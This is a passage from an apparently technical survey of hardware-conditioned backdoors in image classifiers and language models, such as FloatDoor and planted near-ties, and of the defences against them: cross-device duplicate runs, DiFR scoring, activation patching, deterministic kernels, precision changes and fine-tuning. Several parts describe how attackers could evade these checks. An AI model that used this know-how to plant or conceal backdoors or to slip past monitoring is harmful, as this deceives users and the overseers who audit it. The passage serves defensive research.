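Direction probably distinguishes the backdoor better than size does, because FloatDoor's difference points the same way on every prompt, while the direction of ordinary deviations mostly varies. The defender can subtract one platform's activations from the other's and average the result over many prompts. Independent deviations then shrink by a factor of the square root of the number of prompts, to a tenth after 100 prompts, while FloatDoor's signal stays the same size. Platforms may differ somewhat consistently even without a backdoor, since a classifier can learn to recognise them, so this test also needs a clean model for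 comparison.

That clean model is easy to find when the suspect is a modified version of a well-known one, as in FloatDoor's case. But ordinary fine-tuning also changes the weights and may raise or lower the deviations, so the defender should measure several harmless fine-tuned versions before calling a difference unusual. If the attacker trained the model from scratch, the defender has no original to compare it with.

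Reading the activations can also disturb what the defender wants to measure. Loose and colleagues had to modify the vLLM engine to extract them, which slightly changed the compiled computation. The FloatDoor backdoor still worked on the unmodified engine, even though the attackers had trained on activations from the modified one. A planted near-tie is more sensitive to small changes, and might give the correct label whenever the defender reads the activations.

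An attacker who expects such a check can try to make the difference between platforms smaller. During training, Loose and colleagues aimed for a separation of 125 between platforms along the direction that the later layers use. On the H200 and H100 they reached only 68, and the backdoor still worked on most prompts. They did not test for the smallest separation that works, so nobody knows how tight a threshold would have to be to stop the attack.

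## Can duplicate runs in live use catch the backdoor without too many false alarms?

If a backdoor affects many requests, duplicate runs can expose it within hours. A backdoor that fires once, on one chosen picture, also makes the platforms disagree, but that disagreement would look much like the hundred harmless ones a busy service might see the same day. Nobody appears to have tested live duplicate runs against the known attacks, so the statements below about what each design would catch are inferred from how the attacks work.

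Live checks have one advantage over tests before deployment, in that nobody has to guess the attacker's picture or trigger. To use the backdoor, the attacker has to send it to the service, and the duplicate run then processes it too.

### Which requests to run twice

The most thorough design runs every request on two different platforms. If the backdoor is active on only one of them, the outputs disagree each time it takes effect. A service that waits for both runs before answering can also block the bad answers. If it answers immediately and compares later, the wrong answer has already gone out, which is enough for an attacker who needs only one wrong label.

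Duplicating every run doubles the computation for an image classifier. Checking a language model takes less extra computation, because the second platform can process the finished answer instead of generating its own. Processing an answer is three to five times as fast as generating one, according to Karvonen and colleagues, since the model handles all the tokens in parallel. Checking every answer this way adds 20% to 33% to the computation.

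A service can avoid most of that extra computation by re-running only a random sample of requests, or only the near-ties. As in testing before deployment, re-running near-ties is suited to detecting the attack by Möller and colleagues but would probably miss FloatDoor. It would probably also miss the backdoors that combine a trigger with a compiler, because their wrong answers can have a large margin.

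With three platforms, the service can return whichever label at least two of them give. This blocks some attacks without anyone investigating an alarm. Voting works best against the backdoor that is hardest to find in testing, which gives the wrong label on one device and the right label on all the others. It is less reliable against an attack that only makes two chosen devices disagree, because the third device could give either label. If it gives the wrong one, the service returns the wrong label. FloatDoor can also prevent a majority, because Loose and colleagues built versions that start their answers with a different character on each of three platforms.

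The vote helps only if the platforms differ enough in how they compute. On ResNet, a whole A100 and an A100 in MIG mode produce the same bits, so the second run would add nothing. Loose and colleagues also measured only minimal differences between Alibaba's Yitian-710 and AWS's Graviton 4, two server CPUs with related ARM designs. Against compiler attacks, at least one run should use the uncompiled model. One of the DcL-BD backdoors that Chen and colleagues built worked under every compiler they tried, so three compiled copies would all have output the attacker's label.

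| Design | Extra computation | Planted near-tie | FloatDoor's invisible character | Input trigger plus compiler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request on two platforms | 100%, or 20% to 33% for generated text | Flags every firing | Flags almost at once | Flags every firing if one run is uncompiled |
| Random 1% of requests | 1% or less | Usually misses | Flags after a hundred or so requests | Misses unless the attacker uses it often |
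| Near-ties only | Depends on how many there are | Flags every firing | Probably misses | Probably misses |
| Three platforms and a vote | 200% for a classifier | Blocks it if only one platform is wrong | Blocks it if only one platform is affected | Blocks it if only one platform is affected |

### A hundred harmless alarms a day

Suppose an image classifier handles a million requests a day, and two platforms disagree on 0.01% of them for harmless reasons. Both numbers are illustrative. Running every request twice then raises

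1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100

false alarms a day. The assumed rate is at least realistic. In Chen and colleagues' tests of classifiers without a backdoor, compilation changed the label on an average of 0.017% of clean images. The rate ranged from zero to 0.06%, depending on the classifier and compiler, which would mean anything from no false alarms to 600 a day.

If the attacker uses the backdoor once a day, only one of that day's 101 alarms is real. The daily total doesn't reveal it either, because the number of harmless alarms varies with a standard deviation of about 10. Even if the defender knew the harmless rate exactly, it would take 900 days for one extra alarm a day to raise the cumulative total by three of its standard deviations.

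Repeated alarms for the same picture are a better clue to an attack. Slight noise disables the backdoors by Möller and colleagues, so the attacker probably has to send exactly the same pixels each time. A service could find these repeats by grouping its alarms by pixel values. However, harmless pictures can also recur, and some attackers need to succeed only once.

Sampling makes the workload smaller but doesn't make the alarms any more informative. If the service re-runs a random share s of requests, the chance of catching at least one of k firings is

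1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

| Share of requests re-run | False alarms a day | Firings needed for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 299 |
| 10% | 10 | 29 |
| 50% | 50 | 5 |
| 100% | 100 | 1 |

Sampling removes real and false alarms in the same proportion, so the defender can still expect at most one alarm in 101 to be real. A 1% sample is therefore almost useless against a backdoor that an attacker uses only a few times.

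The same 1% sample works well against FloatDoor. The platforms' first tokens differ on at least 84% of prompts, so the first disagreement should come after about 120 requests. The insecure-code version takes longer to detect. If one request in a hundred were a coding task in which a security mistake is possible, a 1% sample of a million daily requests would contain 100 such tasks, more than the 27 to 54 answers per platform needed to detect the difference that Loose and colleagues measured. To compare how often each platform makes mistakes, however, the other platform has to generate its own code, which takes as much computation as the original answer.

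Re-running only near-ties catches a planted near-tie sooner than re-running a random sample of the same size. If 1% of the classifier's requests are near-ties, re-running them takes 10,000 extra runs a day, as a 1% random sample would, but catches a planted near-tie the first time it fires rather than after about 300 firings. It also raises nearly all of the hundred false alarms, because harmless disagreements are also near-ties. A service could re-run the near-ties and a random 1% of everything else for about 2% extra computation, which would cover both FloatDoor and the one-picture attack. An input trigger that the attacker seldom uses would still go undetected.

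Selecting only answers with near-ties saves little when the answers are long, because almost all of them contain one. In Cooper and colleagues' measurements, about 1% of tokens had a margin below 0.1. At that rate, a 500-token answer contains five such tokens on average, and over 99% of such answers contain at least one. The method is more practical when the model's answer is a single decision, such as approving or rejecting a request.

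### Comparing generated text on a fixed prefix

If each platform generates its own answer, the two texts soon differ substantially. Cooper and colleagues, summarising measurements by Yuan and colleagues, report that reasoning models running in bfloat16 diverged on essentially every problem within about the first 100 tokens.

The comparison has to keep the preceding text fixed. The serving platform writes the answer, and the checking platform reads the prompt and that answer in one pass. At each position, the check compares the token the user received with the one the checking platform would have chosen after the same preceding tokens. A difference at token 40 then doesn't affect the comparison at token 41, because both platforms continue from the token the user received.

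Even so, counting mismatched tokens raises too many alarms. At the rate of about 0.3% per token estimated earlier for two GPUs, a 1,000-token answer contains about three mismatches. *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a system for verifying AI services, avoids this by making independent runs identical to the last bit. It argues that a single bit of drift between runs would make honest and dishonest disagreement hard to tell apart. Two different types of GPU normally produce plenty of drift, so a cross-device check has to measure how strongly their outputs disagree.

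Re-checking can be part of normal serving. In *LLM-42* (2026), a verifier checks generated tokens in groups, typically 32 to 64 at a time, and the system rolls back when it finds a mismatch. The system is designed to make answers repeatable on one GPU architecture, so the verifier's hardware would activate the same backdoor as the original run. Running the verifier on another architecture would make this a cross-device check, but would also cause many rollbacks over harmless near-ties between candidate tokens.

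Processing a finished answer in one pass can also change the rounding, because the matrices have different shapes from those used to generate it. A planted near-tie might therefore behave differently in the check than if the checking platform had generated the answer itself.

### How DiFR scores an answer

DiFR, short for "divergence from reference", is the most developed method for this kind of comparison. Karvonen and colleagues built it to detect wrong configurations, such as a provider secretly running a cheaper version of a model, and did not test it on backdoors. The token method described earlier is Token-DiFR, and the activation method is Activation-DiFR.

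Token-DiFR has to deal with random sampling, which can make two runs choose different tokens even if their logits are identical. The software usually samples by adding a random number to each logit and taking the largest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the logit of token i, gᵢ is the random number, and T is the temperature, which sets how much the randomness matters. If both sides use the same random seed, they add the same random numbers, and any remaining disagreement comes from the logits or the settings. The verifier computes the score by subtracting the total of the token the provider chose from the total of its own best token. If the verifier's best token has a total of 12.30, a provider's token with a total of 12.25 gets a score of 0.05, and one with a total of 6.30 gets a score of 6.

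Activation-DiFR compares compressed activations at each token. Both sides multiply the token's thousands of activations by the same random matrix, which reduces them to as few as one or two numbers while roughly preserving distances. The score is the distance between the two results. This method doesn't need a shared seed, but the provider has to save the compressed values, and it can't verify that the provider sampled the tokens correctly.

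The tests used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The last is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. For each configuration, Karvonen and colleagues generated answers of up to 512 tokens to 2,000 chat prompts. The reference was the vLLM engine on an H200 in bfloat16. They counted A100s, models split across four GPUs and Hugging Face's library as possible honest variations. The faulty configurations were:

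- model weights rounded to 4 bits;
- an 8-bit cache for the values the model keeps from earlier tokens;
- a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0;
- a wrong random seed;
- a simulated bug that picked 1% of tokens at random from the top 2 or the top 32.

They averaged the scores over batches of tokens and measured how well a threshold separated honest batches from faulty ones. The next table gives the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models, counting only thresholds that flag at most 1% of honest batches. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing.

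| Fault | Token-DiFR | Activation-DiFR |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 0.998 with 100 tokens | About 0.51 with 16 tokens |
| 4-bit weights | 0.977 with 300 tokens, 1.000 with 1,000 | 0.985 with 2 tokens, 1.000 with 4 |
| 8-bit cache | 0.930 with 3,000 tokens, 1.000 with 10,000 | 0.998 with 16 tokens |
| Temperature 1.1 | About 0.50 with 10,000 tokens | About 0.51 with 16 tokens |

Activation-DiFR should fail to detect a wrong seed or temperature, because these affect only the sampling. On the two smaller models, Token-DiFR detected every fault with at most a few thousand tokens. Karvonen and colleagues also tried cross-entropy, a simpler score that measures how unlikely the provider's token was. Detecting faults such as quantization with this score took five to ten times as many tokens, and a dishonest provider could evade detection by adjusting the temperature.

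Suppose a live service produces a million answers a day, each 500 tokens long. A 1% sample would contain five million tokens, or 5,000 batches of 1,000. At a 1% false-positive rate, about 50 honest batches would raise an alarm each day. A fault in the whole service, such as 4-bit weights, would flag nearly all 5,000 batches and be easy to distinguish from these false alarms. A backdoor that affects one answer would add at most one flagged batch to the roughly 50 false alarms.

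### Looking for rare large scores

Of these faults, the simulated bug is most like a rarely used backdoor. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, averaging the scores failed to detect the version of the bug that picks from the top two tokens. Karvonen and colleagues then set all but the largest 0.01% of scores to zero before averaging, and detection became perfect with batches of 10,000 tokens. But the bug affected about 100 tokens in each batch, so the result is only weak evidence about whether the method could detect a single bad answer.

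This approach might help with FloatDoor's insecure code. If the model on the H200 checks code generated on the A100, it should give a much higher probability to a different token where the insecure version begins. Later tokens may look normal because they continue code that is already insecure. A few large scores among hundreds of zeros would hardly change the average, but a check of the largest scores could catch them.

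The service could raise an alarm whenever a single token scores above a high threshold. When the H200 checked honest answers that Qwen3-8B had written on an A100, one token in 100,000 scored above 4.49. With that threshold, about 0.5% of 500-token answers would raise a false alarm, or 5,000 a day if the service checked all million answers. Another 0.05% of tokens got no finite score because the verifier's sampling filters had discarded them as too unlikely. The filters probably cause many of the large scores too, when a token falls just inside the cut-off on one platform and just outside it on the other. Greedy decoding doesn't use these filters and should produce far fewer large scores.

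### What happens when honest platforms vary

Detection on Qwen3-30B-A3B was weaker with a threshold for several types of GPU. The table shows how much the model's honest runs vary by giving, for each run, the Token-DiFR score that one token in 1,000 exceeded when the reference H200 checked it.

| Run being checked | Score exceeded by one token in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Honest: the same H200 set-up | 0.01 |
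| Honest: four H200s | 0.72 |
| Honest: four A100s | 0.75 |
| Honest: one A100 | 4.02 |
| Honest: H200 with Hugging Face's library | 5.24 |
| Faulty: H200 with 8-bit cache | 1.80 |
| Faulty: H200 with 4-bit weights | 3.07 |

By this measure, an honest run on one A100 looks worse than a model with 4-bit weights. The average score still separates them, at 0.02 for the honest run and 0.05 for the 4-bit model. Karvonen and colleagues could not tell whether the variation came from the mixture-of-experts design or from the software. They left the Hugging Face runs out of the main honest group because including them made the 8-bit cache hard to detect as well.

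Activation-DiFR also lost sensitivity when the two sides used different GPUs. It needed 0.28 bytes of saved data per token to detect the 8-bit cache almost perfectly when both sides used H200s, but 7.25 bytes when the provider used an A100.

A defender can't find a hardware-conditioned backdoor by matching the platforms, because a check on the same platform would reproduce the backdoor. The results for the two smaller models are more encouraging, because their scores hardly changed between GPU types or engines.

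### Finding the layer where a difference arises

After an alarm, the investigator should first rule out different settings. Karvonen and colleagues used Token-DiFR to test five companies that serve Llama-3.1-8B, and three diverged clearly from the reference. Two of the three used an older prompt template, which probably explained much of the difference.

If the inputs and settings match, the investigator can look for the source of the disagreement with the layer-by-layer test that Möller and colleagues ran on their backdoored models. They call it cross-hardware activation patching. With the first i layers on device h₁ and the rest on device h₂, the gap between the two competing labels is

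δᵢ = f(x; h₁ →ᵢ h₂)ₐ − f(x; h₁ →ᵢ h₂)_b

Label a is the answer on h₁ and label b is the answer on h₂. With i = 0, the whole model runs on h₂, so δ is negative. When all L layers run on h₁, δ is positive. The change from δᵢ₋₁ to δᵢ is the contribution of layer i, and all the contributions add up to

δ_L − δ₀ = m₁ + m₂,

where m₁ and m₂ are the margins between the two labels on the two devices. In a planted near-tie this total is tiny, although single layers may contribute larger amounts that cancel out.

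In the vision transformer, most of the shift came from the first layer, which is the model's only convolution. In ResNet and EfficientNet, which consist mainly of convolutions, the shift built up over many layers. The transformer result is hard to interpret because the example compares an A100 with an H100, while the paper's text reports no measurable difference in that layer between those two GPUs.

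Patching alone cannot distinguish an attack from a chance near-tie, because it shows where the hardware's rounding affects the answer, and rounding affects clean models in the same layers. Möller and colleagues traced only backdoored models, so there is no clean trace for comparison. The altered weights may also be in a different layer from the one where the deviation arises.

The method should be more informative for FloatDoor. To train it, Loose and colleagues recorded the activations after the first layers on each platform and fed them into the rest of the model on a single machine. The finished backdoor then worked on the real platforms. Copying early activations from an A100 to an H200 should therefore make the H200 produce the A100's answer, probably with a clear margin. In a model without a backdoor, such a small early difference should change the answer only when the top candidates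 are nearly tied.

### Comparing with a trusted earlier version

As in tests before deployment, a trusted copy of the model from before the suspected tampering helps identify false alarms. If the copy's top two outputs were already nearly tied on the flagged input, the alarm is probably harmless. If the top output led by a large margin, something in the update moved the decision boundary to that input.

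Suppose, again for illustration, that 2% of the harmless alarms also had a large margin in the old version. Two of the hundred false alarms a day would remain, along with the one real alarm, so the investigator would examine three cases instead of 101. The real share depends on how much the update changed the model. Heavy fine-tuning will move many margins for legitimate reasons, so the investigator should measure how far they moved on ordinary inputs. An attacker could avoid this check by choosing a picture that was already close to a tie in the old version, but would then have fewer pictures and wrong labels to choose from.

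The weights can also contain evidence of a backdoor. For the Universal Optimization Backdoor, Wang and colleagues edit one layer's gate matrix, which controls which values pass through part of the layer. In Llama-3.2-1B they change only 2.44% of the matrix, and they argue that this small share helps the backdoor evade checks for edited weights. But their method replaces each selected row with a differently scaled copy of the same vector, so an investigator could look for exactly parallel rows, even without the original weights. An attacker who expected this check could probably add a little noise to the rows.

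FloatDoor is harder to recognise from the weights because Loose and colleagues create it with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that adds a compact change to each selected matrix. Many harmless models differ from their originals in the same way. Comparing the model's activations with those of a clean model, as described earlier, would be more informative.

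## Does removing the hardware differences stop the backdoor?

If two platforms compute exactly the same values, a model gives the same answer on both, so it can't behave well in the audit and badly in use. But both platforms may still give the answer the attacker wants. When Wang and colleagues raised the numerical precision of models containing their Universal Optimization Backdoor, the backdoor became easy to notice in an audit but still worked in about three-quarters of cases.

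A defender can audit on the serving platform, use software that computes the same bits on every platform, or raise the precision until the deviations become very small. Varying the batch size leaves the hardware differences in place but makes them harder for an attacker to predict.

### Auditing on the serving platform

The simplest measure is for the auditor to run the tests on the same type of GPU as the live service, with the same driver, libraries, inference engine, compiler settings, numerical format and batch size. This needs no new software, and it prevents the attacker from reserving the bad behaviour for a platform that the auditor never uses.

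No paper on these backdoors measures this defence, but the published attack results suggest how well it would work. It should work well against FloatDoor's insecure code, because a comparison with the original model would expose the code after a few dozen answers on the targeted A100. Matching also helps after an incident, because an engineer who replays the input at the original batch size should see the same error as the user.

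Removing the hardware differences, like testing on several devices, does little against a backdoor that activates only on one particular picture or a secret trigger, because the auditor still can't guess that input.

The match also lasts only until the software or hardware changes. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* pointed out in 2018 that NVIDIA's cuDNN library doesn't guarantee bit-identical results across versions, and that a deterministic program can give different results on two GPU architectures because the last stage of compilation happens at run time for the particular GPU. A driver update or the addition of H100s to a cloud provider's pool of A100s can therefore make an audit out of date, even if the model is unchanged. The backdoor may well survive the change, as the Universal Optimization Backdoor often did when Wang and colleagues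 moved it from PyTorch's compiler to vLLM.

A service could detect many of these changes with little computation. The auditor would save the exact logits for a few inputs of different lengths, and the service would replay those inputs at the same batch size after every update. A GPU normally repeats its results to the last bit, so any difference would mean that the arithmetic had changed and the audit needed repeating. A perfect match would be weaker evidence that nothing had changed, because an input of another length may use a different kernel.

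An auditor who certifies a model for everyone can't match every platform, so it would be more useful to them if all platforms computed the same bits.

### What a "deterministic" mode guarantees

*OPEN-1B* (2026), which describes a training run that outsiders can audit step by step, distinguishes determinism from reproducibility. A deterministic program returns the same result every time on the same machine with the same software, while a reproducible one returns the same bits on different hardware, such as a CPU and a GPU or two GPU models. The "deterministic mode" in most machine-learning frameworks provides only determinism. Determinism doesn't hinder a hardware-conditioned backdoor, because the backdoor depends on each device rounding in its own consistent way.

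Batch invariance, a stronger property than ordinary determinism, means that a request gets the same result no matter how many other requests share its batch. Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times with greedy decoding. Without batch-invariant kernels, the model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 responses were identical.

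Ordinary kernels change the order of addition with the batch size because they try to keep the whole GPU busy. With many requests, each of the GPU's cores can compute entire sums by itself. With only a few, some cores would have nothing to do, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and merges the partial results. Thinking Machines fixed the order in the three kinds of operation where this happens:

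- **Normalisation** rescales each token's activations. One core computes the whole sum for a token, even if other cores are idle.
- **Matrix multiplication** uses a single kernel configuration for every batch size. This costs about 20% of the speed of NVIDIA's own library.
- **Attention** kernels have to split their sums when the text is long. The solution is to fix the size of the pieces instead of their number. A sum over 1,000 tokens becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232, where an ordinary kernel might use four pieces of 250.

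In a speed test on one GPU, Qwen3-8B generated 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. This took 26 seconds with vLLM's default settings and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. An improved attention kernel reduced the time to 42 seconds, which is 62% longer than the default.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a faster implementation in SGLang, another popular inference engine. Deterministic runs took 34% longer on average with two of the available attention kernels, and 45% to 55% longer with a third. In one test of 50 trials, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs for the same input, while the deterministic mode produced one. The tests varied the contents of the batch but not the type of GPU. In September 2025, the deterministic mode didn't yet support mixture-of-experts models or guarantee identical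 results for models split across more than two GPUs.

Batch-invariant kernels don't make two types of GPU produce identical outputs. Thinking Machines notes that a different GPU or PyTorch version may still return a different value. Fixing the order of operations in software doesn't remove the differences in tensor cores and lookup tables.

Batch invariance could help both the investigator and the attacker. An investigator can reproduce a suspicious answer without knowing how busy the server was. But a busy server will also no longer disrupt a near-tie that an attacker has prepared for one batch size.

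### The same bits on every GPU

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes RepOps, a library designed to give identical results on different GPUs. In a matrix multiplication, it computes many output numbers in parallel but always adds the terms of each one from first to last. RepOps also has its own versions of functions such as the exponential, so their results don't depend on the GPU's built-in approximations.

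The library supports only float32, because NVIDIA GPUs follow the floating-point standard more consistently in that format than in float16. It also requires each set-up to run the model on a single GPU, which excludes many large models.

Arun and colleagues compared its speed with PyTorch's standard float32 operations. A one-billion-parameter Llama model took 58% longer to run on an A100 and 218% longer on the older T4. An eight-billion-parameter version took 98% longer on an A100 with more memory. A service that normally uses bfloat16 would probably slow down even more, since it would also have to switch to float32.

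Microsoft's RepDL (2023) is credited as the first open-source library to achieve reproducibility by controlling the order of operations. RepOps extends this approach to modern language models. *OPEN-1B* covers a wider range of hardware and lets an auditor recheck training steps on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple chips, and x86 and ARM CPUs.

| Software | Same result for any batch size? | Same result on different GPU types? | Extra running time |
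|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines' kernels in vLLM | Yes | No | 62% |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | Yes | LMSYS tested only batch conditions | 34% on average with two attention kernels, 45% to 55% with a third |
| RepDL | Fixed order of operations | Yes, by design | Arun and colleagues give no figure |
| RepOps | Fixed order of operations | Yes, by design, in float32 with one GPU per set-up | 58% to 218% for a small Llama model, 98% for a larger one |

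Another way to get identical bits is to compute in a more precise format and round the result back. Arun and colleagues describe a method by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh that computes in float64, rounds to float32, and records the rounding decisions that could go either way. Training a GPT-2 model took 20% to 40% longer with this method. The method assumes that deviations between devices affect only the extra digits, and Arun and colleagues object that nothing guarantees this.

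The objection is more serious if an attacker chooses the weights. The result of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ depends on the order of addition in float32, and the same is true of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ in float64, so an attacker might be able to construct weights that violate the assumption.

### What identical bits would do to a backdoor

One result by Möller and colleagues is close to a direct test of whether removing the hardware differences stops the backdoor. On ResNet in float32, their attack failed for only one pair of devices, the whole A100 and the A100 in MIG mode, which was also the only pair that computed identical bits.

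If all platforms compute the same bits, FloatDoor has no difference to amplify. A compiler backdoor also fails to distinguish the original model from the compiled one, as long as the compiler keeps the fixed order of operations.

Without hardware differences, a picture that the attacker had planted at a near-tie between two labels would get the same label on every device, but that label might be wrong. An attacker who knew that everyone used reproducible software could also train the model to mislabel the picture on every device, without relying on rounding. An auditor who didn't have the picture would miss this too. The attacker would lose only the ability to hide the error from an investigator who replays the picture on another machine.

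Identical bits also remove the false alarms in cross-device checks, so the tolerance can be zero. Any difference then points to a fault, mismatched settings or a provider who didn't run the agreed model. As with TAO, though, a backdoored model would still pass the check if the provider ran it honestly.

Because the reproducible mode is slower, a company may audit a model in that mode and then serve users in the faster one. This would recreate the gap between the tested and deployed systems that the software was meant to close, as happens when a company tests the original model but deploys a compiled version. LMSYS recommends SGLang's deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

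### Changing the precision

Raising the precision makes the deviations between two platforms much smaller but doesn't eliminate them. The published results look contradictory at first, partly because the papers measure different things.

| Backdoor | Format it was built for | Format it ran in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One picture (Möller and colleagues) | float32 | float32 | Devices disagree in at least 94% of attempts, unless they compute identical bits |
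| One picture | float16 or bfloat16 | The same | Devices disagree in at least 99.75% of attempts, with the same exception |
| One picture | float32 | Mixed precision | Devices disagree in about 25% (vision transformer), 20% (EfficientNet) or 10% (ResNet) of attempts |
| FloatDoor's invisible character (Loose and colleagues) | bfloat16 | float32 | Prompts on which both platforms write their assigned characters: from 100% to 0.0% |
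| Universal Optimization Backdoor with Inductor (Wang and colleagues) | bfloat16 | A higher precision | Attacker's answer after compilation: from 85.0% to 77.1%. Right answer in eager mode despite the trigger: from 89.1% to 23.0% |

Mixed precision stopped most of the backdoors in the one-picture attack, even though it lowers the precision of a float32 model. It does much of the computation in a 16-bit format and keeps the more sensitive steps in float32.

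The likely reason is that the attacker had set the near-tie precisely for float32. Rounding to 16 bits shifts the logits by much more than that tiny margin, so one label is usually clearly ahead on both devices. The deviations between devices also grow in 16-bit formats, which may be why some of the backdoors still worked.

The attack counted as a failure in the test if both devices gave the wrong label, even though users would still get a wrong answer. A defender who changes the format should therefore check whether the picture gets the right label as well as whether the devices agree.

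**FloatDoor.** To approximate LayerCast, Loose and colleagues ran their backdoored Qwen3-4B in float32 on an H200 and an H100, with 200 prompts on each. LayerCast saves memory by storing weights in a 16-bit format and converting them to float32 only for the computation. It comes from the study by Yuan and colleagues described earlier, which also appeared under the title *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

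In float32, the two platforms never both wrote their assigned characters on the same prompt, and the model's benchmark scores didn't change. FloatDoor had learned to amplify bfloat16 deviations, and the float32 ones were probably far too small for it to use. Loose and colleagues report a significant increase in running time but give no figure.

A joint accuracy of zero doesn't prove that the invisible characters disappeared, because the score would also have been zero if both platforms had written the H200's character every time. Loose and colleagues didn't test the insecure-code model in float32, so it is unknown whether that model would write safe code on both platforms or insecure code on both.

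Wang and colleagues' results on the Universal Optimization Backdoor show that a backdoor can spread to both platforms. With higher precision, the models in eager mode gave the right answer on 23.0% of inputs with the trigger. Each task has only two possible answers, so they must have given the attacker's answer on the other 77.0%. After compilation, they gave it on 77.1%. The two rates agree to within about one percentage point for each of the seven models.

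The higher precision seems to have removed almost all of the difference between eager and compiled runs, but it left a conventional backdoor that responds to the trigger on either platform. For two of the models, the attacker's success rate after compilation rose, in one case from 79% to 90%.

This still helps an auditor because a backdoor scanner could now look for the trigger on the audit platform, although nobody has reported trying it.

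Higher precision didn't help against the version that uses 8-bit quantization, where the attacker's success rate averaged about 95% both before and after. Quantization discards digits from the weights themselves, and computing the sums more precisely afterwards doesn't restore those digits.

### Could an attacker build for the new format?

Changing the number format disrupts a backdoor built for another format. The one-picture results show that this protects the defender only if the attacker didn't expect the change. Backdoors built for float32 mostly failed in mixed precision, but when Möller and colleagues built the attack for a 16-bit format from the start, it worked almost every time.

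An attacker could also try to make the backdoor work in several formats at once. In each round, Möller and colleagues produce 256 slightly different versions of the model and look for one that makes the two devices disagree. An attacker could accept only a version that also works in mixed precision. This would make the search harder, but nobody has published how much harder.

FloatDoor would probably be harder to adapt to float32, because it would have to amplify much smaller deviations, but the sum with 2²⁴ shows that float32 is not safe in principle. Loose and colleagues say an attacker who prepares for their countermeasures might get around them, but leave this to future work.

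Float32 also makes harmless disagreements much rarer in language models, as Yuan and colleagues found. This would make a planted disagreement easier to spot, so a defender who has the resources to run float32 could combine it with a cross-device check.

### Varying the batch size

Because the batch size affects the rounding, Möller and colleagues tested whether changing it disables their backdoors, all of which they had built for a batch size of one. They filled a batch with k copies of the target picture on each device, and compared every copy on one device with every copy on the other:

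success rate = (1/k²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ 𝟙[F(x̂ᵢ; h₁) ≠ F(x̂ⱼ; h₂)]

Here x̂ᵢ is the copy at position i, and the term in brackets is 1 if the labels differ and 0 otherwise. The comparison covers all positions because some kernels add numbers in an order that depends on the position in the batch.

Depending on the model, the devices and the batch size, the backdoor's success rate stayed near 100%, dropped to about 50% or 20%, or fell to almost zero. A plausible explanation is that some batch sizes use the same kernels as a single picture and so leave the near-tie intact. Möller and colleagues conclude that batching is not a reliable defence.

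Choosing the batch size at random would make each attempt less certain, but an attacker may be able to send the picture many times. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, ten attempts would give

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

The real chance could be lower, because a particular backdoor may never work at some batch sizes. The attacker could also test the model at several common batch sizes before releasing it.

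There is little evidence for language models. Wang and colleagues report that a batch size of 64 lowered one model's attack success rate from 73.8% to 65.3%, but they used that batch size to train the backdoor, not to serve the model. Loose and colleagues built and tested FloatDoor with a batch size of one, so it is unclear how well the backdoor would work on a busy server whose batches keep changing.

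## Does changing or replacing the weights remove the backdoor?

Changing the weights stopped most of the backdoors in the published tests. One small fine-tuning update disabled at least 94% of the one-picture backdoors that Möller and colleagues built. Fine-tuning was less thorough against some backdoors that need an input trigger, and a defender who doesn't have the trigger can't check whether it worked. Restoring trusted weights, if they exist, is more certain to remove the backdoor.

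### Why a small change should be enough

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, usually on a small set of examples. According to *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), it generally leaves part of a conventional backdoor's hidden behaviour in place. Clean examples don't contain the trigger, so training on them may barely affect what the model does when the trigger appears.

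A planted near-tie should be much easier to remove. It works only while the gap between the top two logits is about as small as the rounding differences between the devices. Almost any change to the weights moves the gap by more than those differences, so the defender doesn't need to know which picture the attacker chose.

FloatDoor depends on how the model's first layers round on each platform, not on near-ties. Loose and colleagues warn that any weight update can change this rounding and erase the signal that the backdoor amplifies, so they kept the first layers fixed while training the backdoor.

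Erasing the signal that distinguishes the platforms may still leave the harmful behaviour in the model. The model might then behave well on every platform or misbehave on every platform, as the Universal Optimization Backdoor did at higher precision.

### Fine-tuning against one-picture backdoors

Möller and colleagues fine-tuned the backdoored models from their main experiment using stochastic gradient descent, a standard training method, with a learning rate of 0.0001 and a momentum of 0.9. Each step used 256 random images from ImageNet's training set. The table shows how many of the backdoors still made the two devices disagree.

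| Model | After one step | After two steps | After three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 5.98% | 2.24% | 0.62% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.34% | 0.11% | 0.22% |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 0.00% | 0.20% | 0.00% |

The ResNet and EfficientNet figures correspond to at most three surviving backdoors out of roughly 900 to 1,000, so the small rises between steps mean little.

A batch of 256 images has only a 0.02% chance of containing a given target picture. The model therefore didn't relearn the right label from the picture itself. More likely, the update simply moved the gap. To estimate how far, suppose that one step shifts the gap by a normally distributed random amount with standard deviation σ, and that the devices disagree within a window of width w. If σ is much larger than w, the share of backdoors that survive is about

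w / (σ√(2π)).

A survival rate of 5.98% gives σ ≈ 7w, and 0.34% gives σ ≈ 120w. Even on the vision transformer, a single step would typically move the gap several times further than the backdoor can tolerate.

As in the mixed-precision test, Möller and colleagues counted a backdoor as removed if the two devices agreed, even on the wrong label. After a random shift, the attacker's label could score higher than the correct one on both devices, perhaps as often as half the time. Further training on clean images would probably restore the correct label in many cases, but they report only whether the devices agreed.

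### Fine-tuning against backdoors with an input trigger

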